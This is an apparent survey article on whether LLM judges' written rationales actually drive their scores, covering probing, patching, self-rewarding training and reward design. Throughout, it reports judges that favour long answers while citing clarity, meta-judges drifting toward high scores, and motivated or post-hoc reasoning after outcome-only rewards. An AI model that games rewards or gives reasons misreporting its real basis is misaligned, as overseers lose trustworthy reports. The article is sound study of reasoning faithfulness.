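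*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates three claims: that information can be decoded from a judge, that the activations can influence its verdict, and that the judge used the information when it decided.

### Ratings without written reasons

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied how two models fine-tuned for grading, Themis and Prometheus, rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. They had GPT-4o insert a single error into each summary, such as a swapped name or a wrong tense, and kept the pairs in which the error changed the rating. They then patched activations from the clean summary into the run with the error and measured how much of the original behavior returned:

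$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

Here $X$ is a measure of the judge's output, such as its expected rating. An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean result, and 0 means it did nothing.

Both models have 32 layers. Before layer 15, the network compares the altered words with their surroundings or with the article and carries the result to the end of the prompt. Later layers turn it into a rating. Vasava and Jiang also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. The rating became readable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, and at the same layers on a second set of news summaries. In Llama-3-8B, which Themis was made from, it became readable at layer 28.

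These layers are all part of computing a single token, so even a verdict that forms "late" forms before the judge has written anything. Both prompts tell the judge to output only a number, so the study can't show whether a verdict precedes a rationale. It does show that the bypass from answer to score can respond to one wrong name without any written reasons. A judge that writes a rationale presumably still has that bypass. The study doesn't show how often the bypass catches errors, because Vasava and Jiang left out the errors that didn't change the rating.

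### Information missing from the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram examined 64 open-weight judges, with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, on 14 datasets. Their main test used 50 judges and the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer in each pair looks better. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes fitted to the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

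Much of that gain could come from a shortcut, because always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels. So the activations contained some information about quality beyond those nine features.

These probes predict the human label rather than the judge's own verdict, so their accuracy is not evidence that the verdict was settled early. On LLMBar, the activations often contained information favoring the better answer while the judge chose the worse one.

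Across eight benchmarks of paired answers, the probes beat a single verdict by 11.7 percentage points on average and an order-averaged verdict by about 7. The gain over a single verdict tended to be larger on benchmarks where length better predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length predicted the label poorly, the order-averaged verdict did slightly better than the probes.

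The advantage also disappeared on two benchmarks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, as in the self-rewarding loop. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, since a judge that sees only one answer can't be misled by differences in length or position. But correlations with human scores were close to zero for both the judges' scores (−0.006 and 0.013) and the probes' predictions (0.017 and −0.053). Because both methods failed, the result is weak evidence that a competent judge's scores would reflect everything useful in its activations.

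For 41 of the judges, the researchers also patched in activations from a run with the two answers swapped. The earliest layer where this flipped most verdicts was typically 58% of the way through the network, while the verdict first became readable with a lens at about 91%. The flip came at an earlier layer than the lens reading in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. These depths are approximate, because the test used ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs of answers per judge. As with Themis, the layers are those at the position where the judge gives its verdict, so a flip at an early layer doesn't mean the verdict was settled before the rationale was written.

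In other interventions, disabling a few attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, reduced position bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a direction associated with length eliminated the preference for longer answers, but agreement with human labels stayed the same. Removing the length bias evidently wasn't enough to make the judges use the better information that the probes had found.

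Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether judges use this information. An appendix table lists a figure of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit" (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). This may mean that about 80% of verdicts were settled before the reasoning was written, but the figure is weak evidence because the table gives no method for it.

Probes can also predict a judge's inconsistency. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that activations from before the verdict predicted whether swapping the order of the answers would change it, for four judges. The paper likewise claims only that probes can predict the change, not that the judge uses the information they detect.

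For a self-judging model, information missing from the verdict is also missing from the training data. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization on LLMBar pairs. The model's accuracy on held-out pairs was 46.3% when the labels came from a judge's verdicts, 78.7% when they came from a probe, and 82.5% when they came from humans. However, fitting the probe requires human labels, which self-judging was meant to avoid.

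### Recognising a reason without acting on it

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found a similar gap without looking inside the model. The judges read a factual claim with its evidence and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. This fact-checking task resembles self-judging only in that a model must weigh reasons and give a verdict.

On 150 claims that the AVeriTeC benchmark labels as conflicting, four judges chose "supported" or "refuted" between 21.3% and 48.0% of the time, even though the prompt included three worked examples and an instruction not to pick a side in such cases.

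To find out whether the judges had missed the conflict, Xu showed them the same claim and evidence in a fresh context and asked whether there was material evidence on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised 29 of the 44 conflicts it had ignored, and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 28 of 45. Both quoted a passage for each side. On claims they had correctly judged to be supported or refuted, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. Xu excluded the other two judges because they often failed to recognise conflicts they had reported in their own verdicts.

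Recognising a reason therefore didn't ensure that a model acted on it. Philosophers call the capacity to recognise reasons receptivity and the capacity to act on them reactivity. But as Xu acknowledges, a direct question about conflict may call up information that played no part in the original verdict.

Another test avoids this problem by having the judge list the evidence for and against the claim, then give its verdict with the list in view. When GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly picked a side, it had already listed evidence against that side in 18 of 27 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33.

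Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable. In one of Xu's examples, the evidence refutes the claim that face masks cause hypoxia in healthy people, but qualifies this for people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A careful reader could still call the claim refuted. Xu planned an independent check of the benchmark's labels but didn't complete it, so it is unclear how many of the "ignored" reasons were just outweighed.

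Xu also checked the verdict token's probabilities for signs of uncertainty. In 279 responses where gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning before its verdict, the chosen verdict never had a probability below 0.99998. In the 57 responses that wrongly picked a side, "conflicting" was never among the twenty most probable tokens. Xu concludes that the verdict copies a conclusion the model has already written in its reasoning, much like the answer letters in Constitutional AI.

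This supports the view that the written reasons determine the verdict at the last step, but it doesn't show what produced those reasons. Even the last step is uncertain, because a judge could be just as confident without writing reasons. When Xu asked for a single letter instead, the verdicts the judge didn't choose were also extremely improbable, though that format had its own problems and the letter didn't always come first.

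### Answers that are predictable before the reasoning

The most direct evidence on early decisions comes from question answering, not judging. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters yes-or-no questions from four tasks. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning. For each task, they used 500 examples to find the direction separating future "yes" and "no" answers, then tested it on 500 more.

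The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
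| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict on tasks where reasoning helped least. On logical deduction, the AUC for the other four models was only 0.69 to 0.78, which suggests that they worked out much of the answer while writing.

A probe may be able to predict a model's answer before the model has settled on it. Suppose a model always needs its reasoning but nearly always reaches the correct answer. A probe that could detect the correct answer would then predict the model's answer too, even though the model needed the reasoning to reach it. Cox and colleagues therefore also changed the reasoning. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers, so the models mostly didn't need the text.

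Misleading reasoning could still overturn a model's strong early leaning. On the anachronism task, where answers could be predicted almost perfectly before the model wrote anything, replacing the reasoning with a version that implied the wrong answer changed more than half of the answers in every model.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction. This often flipped the answer, and more often than random changes of the same size did. Sometimes the model invented a false premise to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times it gave true premises and an answer that didn't follow from them. The invented premises could have caused the new answers, but an answer that contradicts its own premises must have had another cause. Steering rarely flipped the answer in a model trained to reason at length.

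*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on whether a model decides to call a tool, such as a search function. Calling a tool isn't judging either, but the models tested, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, do write long reasoning traces. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. Predictions became less accurate early in the trace, then nearly perfect by its end. The initial prediction matched the final one over 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the trace may have changed the decision.

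At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first. Steering with an unrelated direction of similar size flipped none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

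Steering had more effect when Qwen reasoned first. On one benchmark, it made Qwen call a tool in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. One would expect the opposite if the reasoning didn't influence the decision. The steered reasoning may have helped to change the decision, or the effect may have accumulated because steering continued throughout a longer text.

Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token after the prompt, and Esakkiraja and colleagues steered it on both the prompt and the generated text. Neither study changed only the model's early leaning, so a flipped answer could have come from the changed leaning, from the altered reasoning, or from steering while the model gave its answer.

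### When an edit changes how the model uses its reasoning

Interventions can also make reasoning look less important than it normally is. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in written steps. They changed a digit in one step and checked whether the next result changed to match, which it did 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it used the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

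Kang and colleagues then let the model continue freely after an edit and labeled 60 continuations by hand. In 73.3%, the model explicitly corrected the error, and in 3.3% it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the remaining 23.3%, it reached the correct answer by adding an unnecessary detour or ignoring its own steps. They conclude that some steps compute the answer and others justify it. They also point out that the corrections are ambiguous, since a model might "find" an error because it already had the answer.

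The result also depended on which layer they altered. For one addition step, they changed the activations at a single layer instead of the written digit. Changes in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly did not change the result. An early change may give the network time to detect the inconsistency and compensate for it, and a late change may come after the network has computed the result.

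To test this, they froze the attention pattern, which sets how much each position draws on each earlier one. The model followed the edited digit 21.1% of the time when attention was free to adjust, and 73.3% of the time when attention was fixed to a pattern from unedited runs. With a pattern from other edited runs, the figure was 14.7%, so freezing alone doesn't explain the increase. The model apparently draws less on a step that has been edited.

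Addition is very different from judging, but the finding complicates experiments that edit a judge's written reasons. If a score stays the same when the rationale is corrupted, the judge's own rationale may still have driven the original score. This could explain part of the drop that Somov and colleagues found when they edited program traces. But freezing attention is also artificial, so 73.3% doesn't measure ordinary reliance either.

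### Separating an early leaning from a driving rationale

An early leaning and a driving rationale are compatible. Let $L$ stand for the leaning that the answer $X$ produces before the judge writes anything. It could affect the score $S$ through the rationale $R$, directly, or in both ways:

$$X \to L \to R \to S \qquad \text{and} \qquad X \to L \to S.$$

A judge that leans towards a low score may write harsh reasons, which then lower the score. A probe could predict that score before the reasons are written, even if the judge would have given a higher one after more favourable reasons.

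If a model gives the same answer different scores on repeated runs, its leaning before the rationale can't fully determine the score. The activations before the rationale are the same in every run, apart from tiny numerical differences, so a probe applied to them can't explain why one run ends in a 3 and another in a 5. If scores have a total variance of 1.0 and repeated scores of the same answer have an average variance of 0.3, the probe can explain at most 70% of the total variance.

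An experimenter would have to change the leaning and the rationale independently to separate their influences, and none of these studies did this with a judge. The experimenter would first collect a model's scores for its own answers and find the direction in its activations, just before it writes the rationale, that separates high scores from low ones. The model's own answers are needed because Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a probe fitted on one benchmark transferred poorly to another.

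The experimenter would then steer the judge only during the prompt, before the rationale begins. For each steered leaning, the experimenter would paste in either a critical or a favorable rationale and let the judge give a score. Both rationales should come from the judge's own repeated assessments of that answer, and neither should state the score. Using the judge's own text should also reduce the kind of reaction to tampering that Kang and colleagues observed.

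The table shows invented scores for three judges.

| What affects the score | Low leaning, critical rationale | Low leaning, favorable rationale | High leaning, critical rationale | High leaning, favorable rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Even in the second row, the leaning might decide which rationale the judge would have written. An experimenter could test this by letting the judge write freely under steering, then pasting that text into a run without steering. Suppose steering lowers the score from 4.0 to 3.0, and the pasted text alone lowers it to 3.2. The text would be enough to produce 0.8 of the one-point drop, so most of the leaning's effect could pass through the rationale.

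The test would need two controls. Steering by the same amount in random directions would show whether any disturbance lowers scores. Repeating the test on a reversed scale, where 1 is the best score, would show whether the direction represents the model's judgment of the answer or just a tendency to write a particular number.

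## How training and rewards affect the link between reasons and scores

A judge's training may affect whether its reasons determine its scores. Training can reward good reasons, correct scores, or scores that depend on the reasons. The basic self-rewarding loop does not directly reward any of these, because it trains the model only on the answers.

### Which tokens the self-rewarding loop trains

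For each preference pair, direct preference optimization adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $y^w$ the preferred answer, $y^l$ the rejected one, $P_{\text{ref}}$ the fixed reference model and $\beta$ a constant, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.1. The formula includes the probabilities of answers but not of rationales.

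However, the same weights produce the next round's rationales, so training on answers can change the judging indirectly. The model's agreement with human rankings rose from round to round even though Yuan and colleagues added no new examples of judging. They suggest this happened because the model got better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge.

The model trained on rationales once, before the first round. The human rankings behind the 1,630 judging examples came without rationales, so a version of the model fine-tuned only on human-written answers wrote them. Yuan and colleagues accepted its judgments if the scores ordered the answers as people had, so even at this stage they selected rationales by their scores.

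### Two rounds with an unstated liking for length

Suppose a judge scores each answer ten times, and the average equals the answer's merit (the score a careful reader would give) plus half a point for every 100 words. The rationales describe high-scoring answers as clear and low-scoring ones as unclear, without ever mentioning length.

| Answer | Round 1: words | Merit | Score | Round 2: words | Merit | Score |
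|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 180 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| B | 160 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 240 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| C | 240 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 320 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| D | 120 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 200 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

In round 1, the loop trains the model to prefer C to D, although A is the best answer. The model's answers get longer, and in round 2 C beats D again. The average score rises from about 4.1 to 4.5, while average merit stays at 3.35. Someone who read only the rationales would conclude the model was learning to write more clearly.

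An answer's length might raise its score directly, which would make the judge's stated reason, clarity, a rationalization. Or the length might lead the judge to write "clear", and that word might then raise the score. Both judges would produce the same preference pairs, so the training loop can't favor either.

The answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment also grew longer from round to round. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They took the shortest of the answers scoring near the top as the preferred answer, and the longest of those scoring near the bottom as the rejected one. If "near the top" means the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, the cut-off in round 1 is 4.18. A, the best answer, then replaces C as the preferred answer in the pair.

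This rule kept the average length at 2,003 in the fourth round of the experiment, compared with 2,212 without it. But it corrects only the pairs, so the judge can still favor longer answers while praising clarity.

### Training a model on comparisons of its own judgments

Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to train their model, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to judge answers better. The model writes seven answers to each request and judges each answer 11 times. They then select the answer whose scores vary most. Acting as a meta-judge, the model compares its judgments of that answer in pairs and decides which judgment in each pair applies the rubric more accurately.

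The meta-judge compares each pair of judgments in both orders. If 60% of its choices favor the judgment shown first, a win from first position counts 0.4 and a win from second position counts 0.6. The method converts these weighted wins into Elo ratings. The highest- and lowest-rated judgments form a preference pair, and direct preference optimization trains the model on these pairs alongside the usual pairs of answers. Wu and colleagues trained the model's judging this way in the first two of four rounds.

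In this method, the training data includes the rationales. Both judgments in a pair concern the same answer, so training favors one rationale and score over another. The meta-judge only reads the judgments and doesn't edit a rationale to test whether the score changes with it. The method can therefore select for reasons that lead the meta-judge to prefer a judgment, but it has no direct way to select for reasons that determine the score.

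Wu and colleagues found that when two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. After two rounds of training on the meta-judge's choices, the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7. The meta-judge also tended to choose longer judgments, so the researchers filtered out pairs in which the chosen judgment was too long.

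Comparisons between judgments with the same score are the most revealing, because those judgments differ only in their rationales. Measured bias towards the first position rose from 47.8% to 87.8% for these comparisons, and from 41.1% to 56.2% when the scores differed. Showing each pair in both orders cancels much of the bias, but a choice that depends on position doesn't show which rationale is better. So by the second round, the meta-judge was mostly selecting high scores.

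The method still improved the answers. After a correction for length, the final model won 39.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while a version without the meta-judge won 35.5%. The evidence that it improved the judging is weaker. On 170 pairs, the final model agreed with GPT-4's preference 57.4% of the time and the version without the meta-judge 53.0%, a difference of seven or eight pairs. On pairs made up of each model's own highest- and lowest-ranked answers, the two final models were practically equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings rose early in training, but the gain didn't last.

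### Rewarding only the verdict

Other judges learn from pairs of answers in which the developers already know which is better. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 such pairs for *J1*, a representative method. For ordinary requests, the worse answer responds to an altered version of the request, and for mathematical problems it is wrong. The judge writes its thoughts and then a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. It receives a further reward only if its verdicts are correct with the answers shown in both orders. On JudgeBench, which also requires correct verdicts in both orders, the method raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 48.6% to 60.0%.

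Unlike the self-rewarding loop, this training updates the model on the tokens of the rationale. But it gives the whole judgment one reward, and *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that each token therefore gets the same credit. If the verdict is correct, a false criticism gets the same reward as a true one.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show that the expected reward depends only on the probability of the correct verdict $v^*$. Two judges can therefore earn the same reward while writing very different rationales. A short calculation shows when such a reward will nevertheless improve the reasons. For a prompt $x$, the average benefit of writing a rationale $r$ is

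$$P(v^* \mid x, r) - P(v^* \mid x).$$

Suppose half of a judge's rationales check the answers against a word limit in the request. The judge is right 90% of the time after these rationales and 50% of the time after the others, or 70% overall. Rationales that check the limit are therefore 20 percentage points more accurate than the judge's average, so training will make them more common. If the judge were instead right 70% of the time whatever it wrote, the reward would not directly favor better reasons.

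The reward can even weaken the link. If a judge writes a bad argument for the wrong answer, it gets full reward for ignoring that argument and picking the right answer, and no reward for following it.

Experiments on reasoning tasks fit this account. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at each token and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. If $p_k$ is that probability after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, their measure of causal importance is

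$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero when the two probabilities are equal. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. The reasoning became less important on 19 tasks, and on 18 its final importance was below 0.1. Tasks where it mattered little at the start tended to end the same way. For tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and uninformative, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Importance rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

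Experiments that edit a model's reasoning give similar results. *RFEval* compared differently trained versions of the same models and found that reinforcement learning can make them less faithful when someone alters their reasoning. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), which studies models that reason before rating images, cites a study by Jia and Mu in which models followed corrupted steps less after training for reasoning.

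Verdict rewards can also improve rationales. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), reinforcement learning on verdicts improved the evidence that a judge of speech recordings cited, even among cases with the same verdict. Listening for a specific mispronounced word may help a judge reach the right verdict, in which case the reward would favor mentioning that word. But better evidence in the rationale doesn't establish that the verdict depended on that evidence.

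### Rewarding agreement with human reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons stated by models that judge text with those of human experts. The researchers, mostly at Alibaba's Qwen team, started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between two answers and explained why. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into reasons that each made one specific point, and kept examples with three to seven reasons.

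The judge lists its own reasons before its verdict. Another language model then compares each human reason $i$ with each of the judge's reasons $j$ and gives the match a value $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1. A vague remark such as "the code has errors" shouldn't count as a match for several specific faults, so each reason can belong to only one match. The total for an example is the best such matching $\pi$:

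$$S = \max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}.$$

Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers over $N$ examples,

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|},$$

where $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons in example $k$. Every judge lists the same number of reasons in the evaluation, so a judge can't raise its score by writing a longer list.

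In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert chooses answer B and gives four reasons. Answer A leaves out the product name, uses unsuitable hashtags and exceeds the limit, while answer B omits the required idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also choose B. The reasons from o3 match three of the expert's four, for a score of 0.75. o3-mini cites B's emoji, labels and heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the actual length, and matches none of the expert's reasons.

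Across the benchmark, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of 19 models reached only about 0.4. The measure seems stable, since two different models doing the matching gave nearly identical results ($R^2 = 0.983$). But 1.0 may not be a realistic target, because a judge can find a valid reason that the human expert didn't write down. Agreement between two human experts would be a better standard.

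Wang and colleagues then used the matches as a training reward. It favors judges that put the matching reasons first:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{reason } k \text{ matches}],$$

where $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match, the reward is $(1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4 \approx 0.60$. If its third, fourth and fifth match instead, the reward is about 0.36. The final reward is a product,

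$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}},$$

with $R_{\text{outcome}}$ equal to 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A correct verdict with no matching reasons therefore earns nothing.

| | Before training | Verdict reward only | Product reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
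| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The judge earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts on the training data under both kinds of training, so a developer who tracked only that reward would have missed that the reasons were getting worse. On JudgeBench, the 30-billion-parameter judge reached 82.0% accuracy when trained with the product reward, compared with 75.7% with the verdict reward. The product reward improved rationale consistency much less on creative writing, where different people had supplied the reasons, so the judge may partly have learned what the HelpSteer3 annotators tend to mention.

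Rationale consistency measures whether a judge's reasons agree with human reasons, not whether they determine its ranking or accurately report what did. A judge could pick an answer because it is longer, then list the faults an expert would find in the other one. If the longer answer were right, the judge would earn the full product reward even though none of its stated reasons affected its choice.

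When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the rationale, the model learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its reasoning, so rewarding the right reasons evidently doesn't make the verdict follow from them. The product reward, which also requires a correct verdict, discourages open contradictions, but the model can still reach a correct verdict without relying on its rationale.

The product reward plausibly still makes the stated reasons drive the judge's choice more strongly. To report that an answer exceeds 100 characters, for example, the judge has to check, and the result is then in the text when it chooses. The judge's better accuracy on JudgeBench is consistent with this, but also with the judge having become better at evaluating answers directly. Replacing the listed reasons with opposite ones, both before and after training, would help distinguish these explanations.

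### Rewarding reasons that support the verdict

Sun and colleagues object that a rationale can differ from a human explanation and still be sound. Their method, DeCert, needs no human explanations. It checks whether the claims in a rationale are true, cover the important differences between the answers, and are sufficient for the verdict.

To check sufficiency, the method gives each criterion $k$ a weight $\omega_k$ and a range $[L_k, U_k]$ within $[-1, 1]$, where positive values favor answer A. If the rationale doesn't mention a criterion, its range is all of $[-1, 1]$. If the judge chooses A, the guaranteed support is $\sum_k \omega_k L_k$, the lowest total for A that is consistent with the rationale.

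Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.5, completeness 0.3 and style 0.2. The rationale establishes that A is at least 0.5 better on correctness but covers neither completeness nor style. The guaranteed support is $0.25 - 0.3 - 0.2 = -0.25$, so the rationale doesn't guarantee the verdict. If it also establishes a tie on completeness, the support rises to 0.05, and the verdict follows regardless of how the answers compare on style.

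When all of a judge's sampled verdicts on a pair of answers are correct, DeCert uses the best and worst rationales as a preference pair for training, provided their quality differs enough. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge trained this way scored 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 48.3% when trained on verdicts alone. However, DeCert rewards rationales for logically supporting the verdict, and a rationale can do that even if the judge would have given the same verdict without it.

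### Learning to justify what earned a reward

Training can also instill a preference that later shapes the model's reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to reason and then respond. Depending on the run, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, for recommending the safe or the risky option, or for recommending an immediate or a delayed payoff. As in the self-rewarding loop, they sampled several responses and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

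They then gave the models written principles that called for the opposite behavior. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and in their reasoning they increasingly reinterpreted them or played them down. A model trained to recommend safe options argued for safety when the principles favored risk, and a model trained to recommend risky options did the reverse. In these runs, the reward determined which options the models argued for.

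Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, which emphasizes the reasons for a desired outcome and minimizes those against it. They distinguish it from unfaithfulness, since the text could accurately record a biased process. Motivated reasons might even drive the response, but the experiments don't settle whether they did. Outside the harmful-request task, the main prompt asked the model what it thought the right response was before it worked through the principles, so much of the reasoning came after a stated preference. With a more direct prompt, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

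Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings were within one point of a human rating in 46 of 50 cases, so the trend probably isn't just an artifact of the automatic rater.

This study did not involve judging answers, but a judge that has learned to prefer long answers might respond similarly to a rubric that demands conciseness, for example by calling a long answer concise for its scope. A meta-judge might miss this. An untrained copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly flagged some violations when it saw only the response, but approved them after reading the reasoning. Wu and colleagues built their meta-judge from the same Llama model, but first trained it for judging.

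### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

A more direct approach is to reward the model when its answer depends on what it wrote. Somov and colleagues did something similar by training models to follow edited checklists. Yu and colleagues added CIR to the reward for correct answers, along with a measure of whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures improved, and the model was as accurate as one rewarded only for correct answers.

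But Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CRoS* that rewards based on deleting steps or inserting errors can make reasoning less informative and reduce self-correction. Self-correction can fall because a model that notices an inserted error and fixes it keeps its original answer, which the reward treats as a sign that the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning.

Their alternative shuffles the steps of the reasoning without changing their content. If $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after reasoning $s$, and $\tilde{s}^{(1)}, \ldots, \tilde{s}^{(M)}$ are shuffled versions, the measure is

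$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)}).$$

Among correct responses to the same question, those with a higher $F$ receive a larger reward. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way scored 46.8% on unfamiliar logic problems and games, compared with 41.8% when the reward depended only on correctness. When a hint in the prompt changed its answer, the model acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time, while the best competing method reached 20.2%. This is some evidence that rewarding a model when its reasons drive its answers can also improve how it reports what influenced them.

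The causal claim is limited because a frozen copy of the model from before training calculates $F$, so the reward measures how much that copy depends on the order of the steps. The model being trained could learn to write text that the copy depends on, while its own dependence on that text falls.

Shuffling would also work poorly for judges, because the points in a rationale ("relevant", "clear", "gives no example") often make equal sense in any order. A judge could rely on them completely and still get an $F$ near zero. A better reward would be based on changing each point to its opposite while keeping the length similar. It would also have to exclude sentences that state the score.

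### What each reward leaves open

The invented judge that likes length shows how much a judge can get away with under each reward.

| Reward | What it can secure | How a judge could earn it while still favoring length |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only (self-rewarding loop) | answers that the judge scores highly | write anything in the rationale |
| Meta-judge's preference | rationales and scores that the meta-judge likes | give a high score and justify it persuasively |
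| Correct verdict | accuracy on the training comparisons | choose the longer answer where that is usually right |
| Correct verdict and human reasons | accuracy, with reasons people recognize | choose the longer answer where it is right, then recite its real merits |
| Correct verdict and sufficient support | accuracy, with an adequate argument | choose the longer answer where it is right, then build a sound case for it |
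| Dependence on the rationale | a score that responds to the text | let length determine what the rationale says |

Even a perfect dependence reward would leave the last possibility open, because it tests only the step from the rationale to the score, not how the model gets from the answer to the rationale. To reward reporting, a developer would also have to change the answer. For example, a program could pad an answer, check whether its score rises, and give credit only if the new rationale mentions the added length. This test could run in the self-rewarding loop without human labels, although someone would still have to choose which features to vary.

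## What it takes for a person to judge for a reason

People also state reasons for verdicts that may have had other causes. Suppose a teacher, Mara, fails a history essay and writes that it cites no evidence for its main claim. The criticism is correct and is a good reason to fail the essay. But the student was rude to her last week, and she still resents it. Either the missing evidence or the grudge could have led her to fail the essay, and her comment would read the same in both cases.

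### The reason why someone acted

Davidson (1963) pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The missing evidence gives Mara a reason to fail the essay, and she fails it, but it doesn't follow that she failed it because of the missing evidence. Davidson argued that this "because" is causal, so a reason explains an action only if it helped to cause the action.

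Davidson called the relevant kind of reason a primary reason. It consists of a favorable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a value or a sense of duty) and a belief that the action is of that kind. Mara wants to fail essays that don't support their claims, and she believes that this essay doesn't. She may also want to get back at the student and believe that a fail would do it. Either pair would make sense of her decision to fail the essay. Davidson called this kind of explanation "rationalization", by which he didn't mean a false excuse. But we can't tell just from the fact that both pairs make sense of her decision which one led her to fail the essay.

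The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents the argument as depending on the claim that people have many reasons for what they do but act on only one. That is slightly too simple, since Mara's two motives could have worked together. But the causal account can allow for this, because an action can have several causes.

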